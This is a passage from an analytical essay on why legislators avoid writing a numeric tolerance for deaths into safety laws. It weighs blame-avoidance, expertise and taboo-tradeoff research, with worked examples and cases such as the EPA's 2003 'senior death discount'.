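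Evidence from real controversies is scarcer. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023), in *Blame Shifting and Blame Obfuscation*, studied whom people blamed in media coverage of two disputed European Union policies, one from the financial crisis and one from the migration crisis. Governments received a smaller share of the blame when the body carrying out the policy was independent of them. When that body was outside government, there was also less blame overall. Two policies are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways, but the result suggests an independent commission protects a legislature from blame more than a department it controls does.

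### Losing the credit as well

The disguise theory of Fiorina and Aranson and colleagues requires legislators to shift blame and still keep enough of the credit to gain from delegating. In the earlier worked example, a member gained only because he kept 60% of the credit and 30% of the blame. The 30% is close to the Zurich result, in which delegators kept 31% of the punishment, but the 60% looks too high.

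Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022), in *Receiving Credit*, ran the same game online with American students, but let the receivers give rewards. Deciders got a smaller reward if a delegate chose the fair split than if they chose it themselves, so delegation lost them credit as well. In a survey experiment, *Private Contracting and Citizen Attitudes Toward Local Government* found an even worse outcome for politicians. People were more likely to blame local government for a private contractor's failures than to praise it for the contractor's successes, which is the opposite of what the theory assumes.

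Politicians act on what they believe voters will do, and Dynes and Fox (2020), in *Delay, Delegation, and Obfuscation*, asked them. In 2014 they surveyed thousands of American mayors and city councillors about a fictional councillor, Mr Jones. His council had to decide, shortly before an election, whether to let a developer build shops on a green space. The officials estimated how a voter who wanted to keep the green space would react, on a scale from −10 to 10:

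| Outcome | Mr Jones voted for it directly | He delegated the decision to a zoning commission |
|---|---|---|
| The voter gets her way | +4.9 | +0.8 |
| The voter loses | −5.0 | −2.5 |

The officials thought that delegating would halve the blame but remove five-sixths of the credit. Dynes and Fox had predicted the reverse. In the earlier worked example, an open vote brought the member 100 in credit and 120 in blame. If he kept 16% of the credit and half of the blame, delegating would give:

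(0.16 × 100) − (0.5 × 120) = −44

That is worse than the −20 he would get from voting openly. On these beliefs, delegation is better than an open vote only if the blame is at least 1.7 times the credit. A law that tolerates deaths could easily meet this condition after a disaster, when the victims have been identified and few people feel grateful for slightly cheaper goods. The disguise theory may therefore fit such laws better than it fits ordinary regulation, but mainly because legislators have so little credit to lose.

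The officials still favoured delegation. When Mr Jones's voters were split 51 to 49, about 70% of those who could choose between delegating and a direct vote thought delegating was better for his re-election or that he would probably delegate. But 64% gave the same answer when his voters were split 80 to 20, although a direct vote could have pleased most of them. The risk of angering half the electorate therefore explains only a small part of the preference.

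Dynes and Fox suggest that people who lose from a decision may be more likely than people who gain to find out who made it. They also found signs that officials expect voters to see delegated decisions as better informed. A few officials pointed out that zoning commissions always handle such questions where they live.

### Excuses after the fact

Members of Congress who voted openly for a risk limit could still defend themselves afterwards. McGraw (1990), in *Avoiding Blame*, tested twelve explanations a hypothetical assemblyman might give for supporting an unpopular budget bill. Some were excuses, which deny or reduce responsibility, and others were justifications, which accept responsibility but defend the decision. Explanations that appealed to past or future outcomes were effective. A legislator who had accepted a risk of death could similarly argue that fewer people died under the law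 than under the one it replaced. Participants in the study also felt considerably warmer towards the assemblyman than towards the bill.

Blaming someone else may be a poor defence. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, asked Americans to judge elected executives after real and invented crises. Executives who accepted blame kept more support than those who deflected it, mainly because accepting blame made them look like better leaders. Deflecting blame either had no effect or made people think worse of them. These results held however severe the crisis was and after accounting for party loyalty.

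This finding casts doubt on how much members of Congress gain by publicly attacking an agency after a disaster. It is weaker evidence against delegation itself, because a legislature that delegates really does give the decision to someone else, while a politician who deflects blame only claims that someone else was responsible. The participants were also judging executives, whom people expect to lead, and one of 535 members of Congress probably has less to gain from looking like a leader. And a governor who apologises for managing a storm badly hasn't admitted to accepting the deaths in advance, as a legislator who voted for a numeric risk tolerance would have.

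### Why voters don't punish the act of delegating

If delegation lets politicians escape blame, voters could respond by punishing anyone who delegates, but they may not notice the delegation. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) cites research in which even highly motivated citizens failed to grasp the difference between a statute and a regulation. The volume of rules makes delegation even harder to notice. In 2013, US federal agencies completed more than 2,800 rules, while Congress passed 72 public laws. Voters must also judge a politician's whole record at once in an election, and few will choose a candidate because of one vote to delegate.

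The receivers in Zurich knew everything and still punished delegators lightly, so ignorance can't be the whole answer. Fox and Jordan (2011), in *Delegation and accountability*, offer another explanation, which works even if voters are rational. Delegation is often sensible because the agency knows more than the politician, so voters who see him delegate can't tell whether he wanted better decisions or to hide his own preferences. This gives him some plausible deniability.

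A hypothetical calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that half of all legislators secretly serve an industry and the other half serve the public. If a limit that allows 340 deaths a year comes to an open vote, all the industry's allies support it. So do 20% of the public-spirited members, who think that the benefits justify the deaths. A voter who sees a member support the limit can work out the chance that he is an ally of the industry:

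0.5 ÷ (0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2)) = 83%

Now suppose that Congress can delegate the decision. All the industry's allies vote to delegate because they expect the agency to be lax, and 80% of the public-spirited members do so because they trust its scientists. For a member who votes to delegate, the chance is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8)) = 56%

The voter has learned almost nothing, since the chance was 50% to begin with. In Fox and Jordan's model, voters are therefore sometimes better off if legislators have less freedom to delegate.

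This deniability should be weaker for a numeric risk tolerance than for most details of regulation, because deciding how many deaths are acceptable is partly a moral question. A challenger could accuse the incumbent of hiding a moral choice behind the agency's scientists. But reporters would then ask the challenger how many deaths he would accept, and he has the same reason as the incumbent not to answer.

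In *Discounting Accountability*, Stephanopoulos disputes the claim, common in constitutional law, that Congress becomes less accountable when it delegates. If most voters don't know how their representative voted on a chemical bill, delegation saves the representative little blame. But a number of deaths would be unusually easy for an opponent to put in an advertisement, so a vote on that number might attract attention that other regulatory votes don't.

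### Expertise and the cost of writing laws

Blame avoidance is one of several competing explanations for delegation. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing a detailed law takes time and requires expertise that members often lack. Delegating saves this effort, but the agency may pursue aims that Congress doesn't share. Congress delegates until the saving no longer outweighs the loss of control.

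Epstein and O'Halloran use airline safety as an example of a subject that Congress will prefer to delegate. It is technical, Congress and the president both want fewer crashes at a reasonable cost, and failures are easy to detect. They add that politicians get little credit when planes land safely and face intense scrutiny when one crashes. This is a blame-avoidance argument, so the blame and expertise explanations overlap even in a case chosen to illustrate the value of expertise.

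The expertise and blame-avoidance explanations differ more clearly on numeric risk tolerances. A toxicologist can estimate how many cancers a given dose of benzene causes, but has no special authority on how many are worth accepting in exchange for cheaper products. If Congress delegated only for expertise, it would often write the tolerated risk into the statute and let the agency work out the matching concentration, as New Jersey's legislature did for drinking water. If legislators delegate to avoid blame, they should find it easier to vote for the concentration, because voters can't tell from "one part per million" how many people will die.

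The reluctance to state a tolerated risk therefore fits blame avoidance better, but uncertainty is an honest reason for some of it. A lifetime cancer risk of one in a million might be cheap to achieve for one chemical and impossible for another, so legislators who don't know the costs could sensibly prefer a word like "unreasonable" to a number they might regret. If uncertainty were the main reason, numeric risk tolerances should become more common in statutes as estimates of risks and costs improve. If blame avoidance were the main reason, they could become rarer, because better estimates make it harder for legislators to deny having foreseen the deaths. Numeric tolerances have stayed rare as risk assessment has improved, which counts somewhat against uncertainty as the main explanation.

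The effort of writing detailed laws is a weaker explanation. It can explain why Congress leaves hundreds of separate chemical limits to an agency, but a single limit such as "one in a million" is short enough to write into a statute. Congress also writes complex tax law in great detail, because the details let members give tax breaks to organised groups. If the work of drafting were the obstacle, Congress would keep short numbers in the statute and delegate the long technical schedules. It would also copy an agency's risk limit into law once the agency had worked it out. Blame avoidance predicts that members would leave the number in the agency's rules, as Congress mostly did with the fixed cancer risk limits that some EPA offices used.

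### Bargaining and distrust

A third rival explanation is coalition bargaining, in which members who disagree about strictness settle on a vague word such as "feasible". If this is right, a law will contain a numeric risk tolerance when members agree on the number, or when one side has enough votes to impose it, and public attention shouldn't make much difference. If members are avoiding blame, they will refuse to state a number even when they privately agree on it, and will be most reluctant when the public is watching. Records of private negotiations could help distinguish the two explanations. If a committee agreed on a number and then removed it before a public vote, that would be good evidence of blame avoidance.

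Legislators may also want to bind their successors. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz describe theories in which a coalition delegates to protect its policy from the next majority. But the political scientist Terry Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, argued that the most direct way to control an agency's future decisions is to write its duties in "excruciating detail". On this view, a majority that expects to lose the next election should be especially keen to put a strict risk limit into law, because its opponents would need a new law to change it. A wish to avoid blame would not give the majority this reason to set a limit.

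A related theory explains delegation as commitment. Governments give control of interest rates to independent central banks partly because politicians would be tempted to allow too much inflation. Legislators might similarly fear that they would overreact to a plane crash, and so leave safety limits to an agency they can't easily overrule. Blame avoidance also predicts delegation to independent agencies if such agencies absorb more of the blame, as Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues found. The theories differ on whether Congress would first state the level of risk it wanted the agency to maintain, since it would have good reason to do so if it wanted to commit itself but not if it wanted to avoid blame.

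Distrust of the executive contrasts most clearly with blame avoidance as an explanation. Epstein and O'Halloran expect Congress to delegate less when the president belongs to the other party, because his appointees are more likely to use their discretion in ways Congress dislikes. Numeric risk tolerances should then be more common under divided government. If legislators delegate to avoid blame, numeric tolerances should be less common then, since a president from the other party is the easiest person to blame. One law is weak evidence, but the one-in-a-million trigger in the Clean Air Act fits the distrust theory, because a Democratic Congress passed it under a Republican president.

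Distrust of an agency should matter especially for deaths because of how Congress supervises agencies. It often relies on "fire alarm" oversight, in which members wait for affected groups to complain. An industry will complain quickly if a limit is too strict, but the people who will die because it is too lax can't complain in advance. A Congress that cared about those deaths and distrusted the agency would therefore have a strong reason to write the limit itself.

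Epstein and O'Halloran studied 257 important laws passed between 1947 and 1992. The average law had 45 major provisions, of which 28% gave discretion to the executive. Congress also attached conditions to this discretion, and about half the laws included deadlines or required agencies to report back. Congress evidently doesn't delegate everything it can. But the count treats all provisions alike, so a law could settle 44 minor questions and delegate the only one about how many people may die. A better test would record, for each safety law in such a sample, whether it contains a numeric risk tolerance, whether the president's party controlled Congress at the time, and how closely the public was following the issue.

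## Why does weighing lives against money provoke outrage?

One explanation for legislators' silence is that they want to avoid blame from people who lose something under a law, such as the families of the dead. Another is that many people think nobody should weigh a life against money. A legislator who says how many deaths he would accept may therefore lose their trust before anyone has died, even if the number is very low.

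### Sacred values

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to compare with ordinary goods. Common examples are life, love, honour and justice. A taboo tradeoff sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, as when a hospital weighs a patient's life against its budget. When two sacred values conflict, as when two patients need the same liver, the choice is called a tragic tradeoff.

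Nobody acts as if life were infinitely important. Even parents don't spend everything they own on their children's safety. Tetlock and colleagues accept this, and they treat a sacred value as one that a community professes, even if its members' choices contradict it. People break the taboo when they openly weigh lives against money.

Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that openly weighing lives against money offends people mainly because some relationships depend on not making certain comparisons. A son who asks his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner, for example, has mistaken a family meal for a purchase, even if the price is fair. Lives and money are also hard to compare, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the outrage, since a shopper who struggles to choose between apples and oranges isn't ashamed of trying.

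Fiske and Tetlock theorise that people organise social life in four ways. In communal sharing, as in a close family, people don't keep accounts of who gives what. In authority ranking, as in an army, rank decides who gets what. In equality matching, as in a car pool, people take equal turns. In market pricing, people compare unlike things by ratios such as prices and wages. People accept each arrangement in its usual place and take offence when someone uses it elsewhere, most of all when someone applies market pricing to a matter for communal sharing. Fiske and Tetlock think Americans treat people's bodies and most basic needs as matters for communal sharing. The value of a statistical life is a ratio of money to risk, so it applies market pricing where most people don't want it.

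People's views of what money should be able to buy can change over time. In the American Civil War a rich man could pay someone else to serve in the army for him, but by the First World War Americans no longer accepted this. Reactions also vary with politics. In the early 1990s Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists to judge ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and sales of things such as organs, votes and the right to adopt a child. On seven-point scales, average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo sales, while libertarians hardly minded. Only 12 of the students were libertarians, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a legislator who puts a price on lives can't count on conservative voters to excuse it because they favor markets.

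### Johnny and the hospital

Tetlock and colleagues then tested whether people object to someone who merely considers a taboo tradeoff. They had 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager who must decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver, and a six-year-old boy needs it as badly as Johnny does.

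Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he found it very difficult and made it only after much time and thought. They all then rated the decision and said whether Robert deserved to lose his job, among other punishments. The average scores, from 1 to 7, were:

| Robert's decision | Outrage if quick | Outrage if slow | Wish to punish if quick | Wish to punish if slow |
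|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo version: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 | 1.66 | 3.13 |
| Taboo version: kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 | 3.35 | 4.13 |
| Tragic version: saved Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 | 3.29 | 1.92 |
| Tragic version: saved the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 2.24 |

In the taboo version, Robert's decision mattered more than how long he took, but thinking for a long time increased participants' outrage whatever he decided. It added 1.92 points if he saved Johnny, which was the choice participants wanted, and 0.57 if he didn't. Participants wanted to punish Robert almost as much for saving Johnny after long thought as for quickly turning him away.

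In the tragic version, where Robert had to choose which of two boys to save, participants were less outraged if he took his time. Average outrage was 3.18 when he deliberated and 4.37 when he decided quickly, and which boy he saved made little difference. Participants seem to have taken long thought as a sign of respect when both options were lives, but as a sign of temptation when one was money.

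People who read the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing, meaning that people exposed to a taboo thought reaffirm the value it threatened. The researchers acknowledge that the story may also have made the need for organs seem more urgent. If legislators react the same way, a debate about the price of lives might end with a strict but mostly symbolic safety law.

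The experiment had eight versions, with only about 28 participants each. It also combined slowness with difficulty, so it can't show whether participants minded how long Robert took or how hard he found the choice. The $1 million would have bought equipment and doctors, which might have saved other patients. Participants seem to have given this little weight, perhaps because the story named Johnny and mentioned no other patient.

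### Long debates and amendments

A legislature can't decide as quickly as Robert could. A bill usually goes through hearings, committee votes, amendments and a floor debate, and each adds to the public record. If voters judge legislators as participants judged Robert, this long process will increase outrage over a taboo tradeoff and reduce it over a tragic one. Even a legislature that chose a very strict limit would lose some goodwill for having considered looser ones.

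Amendments are especially awkward because they reveal prices. Suppose that a bill tolerates 340 deaths a year from a product, and a member proposes to reduce this to 170 at a cost of $3 billion a year. Anyone who votes against the amendment has refused to spend:

$3,000,000,000 ÷ 170 ≈ $17.6 million per death prevented

The cost per life saved is nearly twice the $9 million that Viscusi uses as the value of a statistical life, so many economists would approve of the vote. But an opponent could say that the member let 170 people die to save each American $9 a year.

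The comparison with Robert has limits. He decided alone, while a legislator shares responsibility with hundreds of colleagues. Voters also expect legislatures to debate, so they may infer less about a member's character from a long debate than participants inferred about Robert's from his long hesitation. Few voters watch committee hearings, though an opponent can quote them later.

Fiske and Tetlock had already concluded from their theory that politicians caught putting a dollar value on lives should expect "brief careers", and that officials would therefore hide such tradeoffs, describe them vaguely or pass them to someone else. One of their examples of vagueness is the claim that OSHA "would never put a price tag on life", although workplace rules accept some deaths to limit the burden on business.

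Opposition parties can accuse the government of trading lives for money without making the choice themselves. But a party that expects to govern soon will face the same choice and the same accusation. Fiske and Tetlock suggest that parties that alternate in power may tacitly agree to leave taboo tradeoffs to agencies and courts, which voters seldom watch. That would help explain why delegation survives changes of government. Such an agreement would be fragile, because a party with no prospect of governing has little reason to keep quiet.

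### Explaining the tradeoff to voters

An experiment that Tetlock describes in *Coping With Trade-Offs* (2000) suggests that voters would not forgive a legislator just because he explained his reasons carefully. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan, Tetlock sorted students by whether they were pro-choice, pro-life or ambivalent about abortion, then had them judge politicians who defended their positions in different ways. Some denied that there was any tradeoff. Others admitted the tradeoff and said the right answer was uncertain. The most elaborate explanations acknowledged that both sides had legitimate feelings and gave philosophical reasons for leaning one way.

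A politician's own side trusted and respected him less when his explanation was more complex, which Tetlock calls the "traitor" effect. Opponents gave him little credit for taking their view seriously and, if anything, approved of him less. He did better only with deeply ambivalent people.

Whether this would happen with a vote on acceptable deaths depends on how many voters are ambivalent. Most people have no settled opinion on the right limit for a chemical in drinking water, so a careful explanation might do less harm there than on abortion. But the legislator would have to mention that a stricter limit would save lives and cost money. If most voters already believe that life has no price, both parties may see a legislator who explains why it does as a traitor.

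More recently, Puryear and Gray (2024) found in *Using "Balanced Pragmatism" in Political Discussions Increases Cross-Partisan Respect* that people can win respect from the other party by balancing competing concerns and looking for practical solutions. Tetlock's politicians failed to win that respect, so the style of an explanation may matter as well as its complexity. Even so, respect from opponents wouldn't help a legislator much if he lost the trust of his usual voters.

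### Jurors and the fifty-cent part

Companies that weigh safety against cost can face a similar reaction in court. American juries can make a company pay punitive damages, meant to punish it and deter others, on top of compensation for the victim. The best-known example in this debate is the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. As MacCoun recounts in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to decide against an $11 safety change to each car, even though it expected the change could prevent almost 200 burn deaths. The news caused great controversy.

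Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked whether juries punish companies for taking risks or for analysing them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury imposed $4.8 billion in punitive damages on General Motors after passengers suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of burns with the cost of design changes. Another jury imposed $250 million on Chrysler after a minivan's rear door opened in a crash and six-year-old Sergio Jimenez was thrown out and died. Chrysler had estimated that a better latch would cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per vehicle.

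Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare 50 cents with a dead child. The economist's comparison is between the cost of fixing every vehicle and the value of all the deaths that the repair would prevent. But this comparison doesn't necessarily favour the company. Suppose that Chrysler had made a million of these vans. Fixing them all would have cost:

$100,000 + (1,000,000 × $0.50) = $600,000

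At $9 million per statistical life, the repair is worth making if it has more than about a 1-in-15 chance of saving one life across the whole million. Chrysler thought the latch posed no significant risk, but jurors who disagreed could have condemned its decision on purely economic grounds.

In real cases, it is therefore hard to separate anger at a bad decision from anger at the calculation. Viscusi tried to separate them in an experiment that gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults a story about a car accident, varying whether the company had carried out a risk analysis and what kind. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost, and even a sound analysis didn't protect it.

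Jurors in the experiment imposed larger penalties on companies that followed government practice and put a higher value on life in their analysis. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* suggests that the higher figure acted as an anchor, pulling the jurors' own figures upwards. Voters don't choose a penalty in dollars, so this effect may not apply to legislators. But the experiment gives legislators little reason to think they could avoid anger by putting a higher value on life.

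In a later experiment in Viscusi's *Punitive Damages*, mock jurors also punished companies for balancing risk against cost, although how much they awarded depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

MacCoun accepted the main finding but questioned Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi had attributed it to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. MacCoun pointed out that all the participants knew about the accident, so hindsight alone doesn't explain why they were harsher towards companies that had done an analysis. The versions differed in the company's reason for not spending more on safety, and participants may have thought that saving money was a bad reason. In that case they were disagreeing with economists about what deserves blame, not making an error of judgment. MacCoun also warned that such experiments can show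 that a bias exists but can't measure its size in real trials.

The disagreement between Viscusi and MacCoun matters to a legislature partly because it affects when a vote on acceptable deaths becomes politically dangerous. If hindsight causes the anger, the danger comes only after an accident, but if people object to the reasoning itself, it comes as soon as they hear about the vote.

Punishing companies for such analyses may also discourage them from thinking about safety at all. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi blames the courts' hostility to risk analysis for General Motors' failure to think systematically about product safety, which became apparent when the company recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014. In a companion article, he says only that large jury awards may have had this effect. A legislature afraid to name a tolerable risk could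 similarly avoid asking for the estimates it needs.

### Trust in leaders during the pandemic

Stories about one manager or one company may not show how people judge political leaders. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, tested this with 23,929 people in 22 countries in late 2020, as COVID-19 cases rose worldwide. Participants read about a leader who took a position on one of five disputes over the pandemic, then rated how trustworthy he was and how likely they would be to trust his advice on other issues.

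Three of the disputes were about whether to sacrifice some people's lives or rights for a greater good: giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first, considering ending lockdown, and making everyone carry a device that traced their movements. The other two were about equal concern for all, specifically whether a country should send medicine or protective equipment wherever people needed it most or keep it for its own citizens.

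Leaders who endorsed sacrificing a few people to save many averaged 3.35 on a seven-point trust scale, compared with 4.95 for those who rejected it. Leaders who endorsed equal concern for all people averaged 4.51, compared with 3.98 for those who put their own citizens first. The analysis accounted for whether participants agreed with the policy, so disagreement alone doesn't explain the differences. The results weren't obvious in advance, because earlier research had found that people sometimes see those who would sacrifice a few to save many as more competent.

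Participants also voted for a leader to manage a charitable donation, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. After statistical adjustments, the leader who endorsed a sacrifice had a 21% chance of getting a participant's vote. The leader who endorsed equal concern had a 50% chance, so the advantage he had in the ratings did not appear in the votes. The votes are weaker evidence than the ratings, because nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check on the voting task and one of the two planned analyses was not statistically significant.

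In the three disputes over sacrifice, before any adjustment, about 40% of participants chose the leader who would consider ending lockdown, 29% chose the one who favoured compulsory tracing, and only 15% chose the one who would give ventilators to the young first. These results are hard to explain with a theory based on money. Leaders lost the most votes over ventilators, a tragic tradeoff between some patients' lives and others', and the fewest over lockdown, the dispute that comes closest to weighing lives against the economy.

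One possible reason is that people especially dislike a leader who picks out a group, such as the old, to bear the deaths. If so, a risk limit of one in a million for everyone should cause less anger than a law that accepts a higher risk for some people. Another is that the lockdown leader had already softened the tradeoff by arguing that restrictions were damaging people's overall well-being, without mentioning money.

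### Redescribing the tradeoff

Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once it is redescribed as tragic or routine. For example, people object less to selling organs for transplants once they are convinced that the sales would save patients who would otherwise die, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and wouldn't have to sell their own out of desperation.

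A legislator could redescribe the earlier amendment in the same way. Suppose that the $3 billion could instead pay for medical treatment that prevents one death for every $5 million spent:

$3,000,000,000 ÷ $5,000,000 = 600 deaths prevented

The choice is then between saving 170 people and saving 600, which is a tragic tradeoff. The hospital experiment suggests that a long debate about it might even win the legislature some respect. But this description is honest only if the money would go to the treatment. If companies and their customers would keep the money, the law still trades lives for cheaper goods.

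The legislature could make the tradeoff look routine by debating a technical limit in parts per billion, but this closely resembles the concealment that Fiske and Tetlock describe.

Redescribing these trades also leaves many people unconvinced. In another study *Tetlock and Taboo* describes, 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and in adoptions. Tetlock then asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers, that everyone had a high guaranteed income and that every alternative had failed. 60% were still opposed. These conditions dealt with all the main objections people had given, so those objections can't have been the whole reason for many of them.

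Opponents of a bill can reframe it too. In *The Cost of Conviction*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman reports that people are less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage when an issue is presented in terms of sacred values rather than consequences. If a sponsor presents a risk limit as a choice between two ways of saving lives, an opponent may need only one sentence to turn it back into a choice between lives and money.

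### One named child and 340 strangers

Johnny is an identified life, while the 340 people the product will kill each year are statistical lives, because no one knows who they will be when the legislature votes. The hospital experiment may therefore exaggerate how much anger such a vote would cause.

Suppose instead that Robert's hospital has 10,000 patients, that each faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from old equipment, and that replacing the equipment would cost $1 million. The expected toll is one death, and preventing it costs the same as saving Johnny. But the cost is now $100 per patient for a very small improvement in safety, and a manager who spent the money on something else would probably seem to be making an ordinary budget decision. An experiment that compared this story with the original would test how much of the outrage depends on knowing who the victim is.

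The studies of jurors and leaders only partly explain the outrage. Viscusi's participants judged the company after an accident, when the harm was no longer only a statistic. The disputes in Everett and colleagues' study were about unnamed groups, and leaders still lost trust, so outrage doesn't require a named victim. But COVID-19 was already killing people when participants answered, and many may have pictured someone they knew.

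A 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger comes closer to a vote on statistical lives. As Fiske and Tetlock describe it, participants played officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deciding whether to allow a drug against blood clots. The drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people but might kill 100 or 300 through side effects. Nobody could know in advance who would live or die. Some participants decided anonymously, while others knew they would be publicly accountable.

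Accountable participants were much more interested in delaying the decision for a year if the drug was currently banned and would kill some people, even though the experimenters had told them there was almost no chance of finding a safer drug in that time. They eagerly referred the decision to an invented Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis when they could.

The drug set lives against lives, so these participants faced neither a named victim nor a price. Public accountability was enough to make them avoid the decision, which supports blame avoidance more directly than the theory of taboo tradeoffs. Fiske and Tetlock report this tendency to delay only for drugs that were still banned. Legislators may similarly find it easier to leave an existing cause of death alone than to vote to permit a new one. The experiment shows that people in authority expect trouble over statistical lives, but it didn't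 measure the public's opinion of the officials, so it doesn't show whether that expectation is correct.

Any protection a legislator gets from voting on statistical lives may also be temporary, because the victims can be identified later. Chrysler worked out the cost of the latch before anyone could know that Sergio Jimenez would be one of them, but the jury decided the case knowing who he was.

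## What has happened to officials who stated the number?

US agencies have published prices on life since the 1980s, and most of them caused little trouble. A few caused scandals, after which officials usually withdrew the figure and kept their jobs. Putting a price on life would be dangerous for officials if voters reacted like the participants in experiments on taboo tradeoffs.

### The "senior death discount"

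In 2003 President George W. Bush's administration was promoting Clear Skies, a plan to reduce air pollution from power plants. The EPA estimated the plan's benefits in two ways. According to the Federalist Society, one method valued every statistical life at $6.1 million, regardless of age. The other used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million, about 37% less, for people over 70.

The discount mattered because air pollution mostly kills older people. Kniesner and Viscusi (2024), in *A Tale of the Tails*, report that people over 65 made up 76% of the deaths in the analysis. A 37% discount on all of those deaths would reduce the total value of preventing deaths by:

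0.76 × 0.37 ≈ 28%

Kniesner and Viscusi trace the discount to a British survey. They object that Britons have lower incomes than Americans and that some of the survey's results were not statistically significant.

John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, was the main champion of valuing lives by age. But protesters targeted Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the EPA, who was touring the country to hear older people's views on pollution. *Is the Price Right?* (Herz-Roiphe, 2010) describes organised protests at each of the first five stops. In Los Angeles, demonstrators wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*.

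At the last stop, in Baltimore on 7 May, Whitman announced that the EPA had dropped the discount and had never based a decision on it. Grist quotes her as saying "I'm not in the business of putting a price on life", although the EPA still valued a life at $6.1 million under its other method.

Graham gave up the 37% figure but defended the principle of counting the years of life that a rule would save. He pointed out that some recent analyses had valued each remaining year at $273,000 for older people and $172,000 for people under 65. This still gives older people a lower total in most cases. For someone with 15 years left and someone with 40, the values are:

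15 × $273,000 = $4.1 million

40 × $172,000 = $6.9 million

Senator Joe Lieberman demanded that Graham renounce the whole approach. His letter, in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003), mentions that Whitman had attributed the method to the White House budget office. Blame was moving between two parts of the same administration, while members of Congress attacked both.

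Congress then banned the practice. The House unanimously accepted an amendment against it, and in November Senator Richard Durbin offered the Senate a nearly identical one, supported by 22 organisations. Durbin noted in the debate that about 19 senators were 70 or older (Congressional Record, 2003). He spoke for about five minutes, and the Senate agreed by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. The version enacted in January 2004 barred agencies from using money in that year's spending law to value adult deaths differently by age.

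The ban was an easy way for members to claim credit, because they could defend older voters without saying what a life was worth at any age or choosing between $6.1 million and any other figure.

Whitman left office in June 2003, but she later said she had resigned over a different dispute, about pollution controls at old power plants. Graham stayed until 2006.

### A lower value for everyone

In 2008 the Associated Press compared 12 years of EPA analyses and found that the agency had reduced the value of a statistical life without announcing it. CBS News reported that the value was between $7.8 million and $7.96 million from 1996 to 2003, in 2008 dollars. In 2004 the agency lowered it to $7.15 million for a major air-pollution rule. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA* describes the second reduction, in May 2008, when the agency left out the usual inflation adjustment in a rule on trains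 and boats. This lowered the value to $6.9 million.

A reduction of this size can decide whether a rule goes ahead. The New Republic's *Epa To America* gave the example of a rule that would cost $18 billion and prevent 2,500 deaths. Its benefits at the old and new values would be:

2,500 × $7.8 million = $19.5 billion

2,500 × $6.9 million = $17.25 billion

The rule is worth adopting at the first value but not at the second.

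The EPA said that it had used newer research on what people would pay to reduce risks. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* reports that the agency's air office took a point near the bottom of the estimates in one review of the research and a point near the top in another, then used the midpoint. Viscusi, who co-wrote one of the reviews, objected that this had no scientific basis. The agency's water office never adopted the lower value.

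Senator Barbara Boxer responded with a bill that would have barred the EPA from going below the highest value it had used and required it to raise the value at least once a year. It would also have banned reductions based on age, income, race, illness or disability. A Senate committee approved the bill in September 2008, but the full Senate never voted on it. The EPA eventually went back to its older value anyway, and there is no sign that anyone lost a job over the episode.

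From 2002 until February 2008, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $3 million, less than half the EPA's figure. It then raised the value to $5.8 million, still more than $1 million below the EPA's reduced figure. If people had objected mainly to low values, they should have been angrier at the Department of Transportation. The scandal was instead about the EPA, which had lowered its figure, even though that figure was still the highest in government.

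### When the figure disappears

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two widespread and deadly air pollutants. Joselow (2026), in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*, reported the plan from internal documents. The agency made the change in its analysis of a rule on power-plant turbines, where it said the old estimates were too uncertain.

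The headline overstated the agency's position. Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, replied that it would still consider lives saved when setting limits, according to ABC News (2026). But in the analysis, which Health Policy Watch quotes, the agency commits only to "continue to quantify the emissions" until its modelling improves. Most readers can infer very little about the number of deaths from a figure in tons of pollution. In the same analysis, the agency still estimated that the rule would cost industry about $22.6 million a year.

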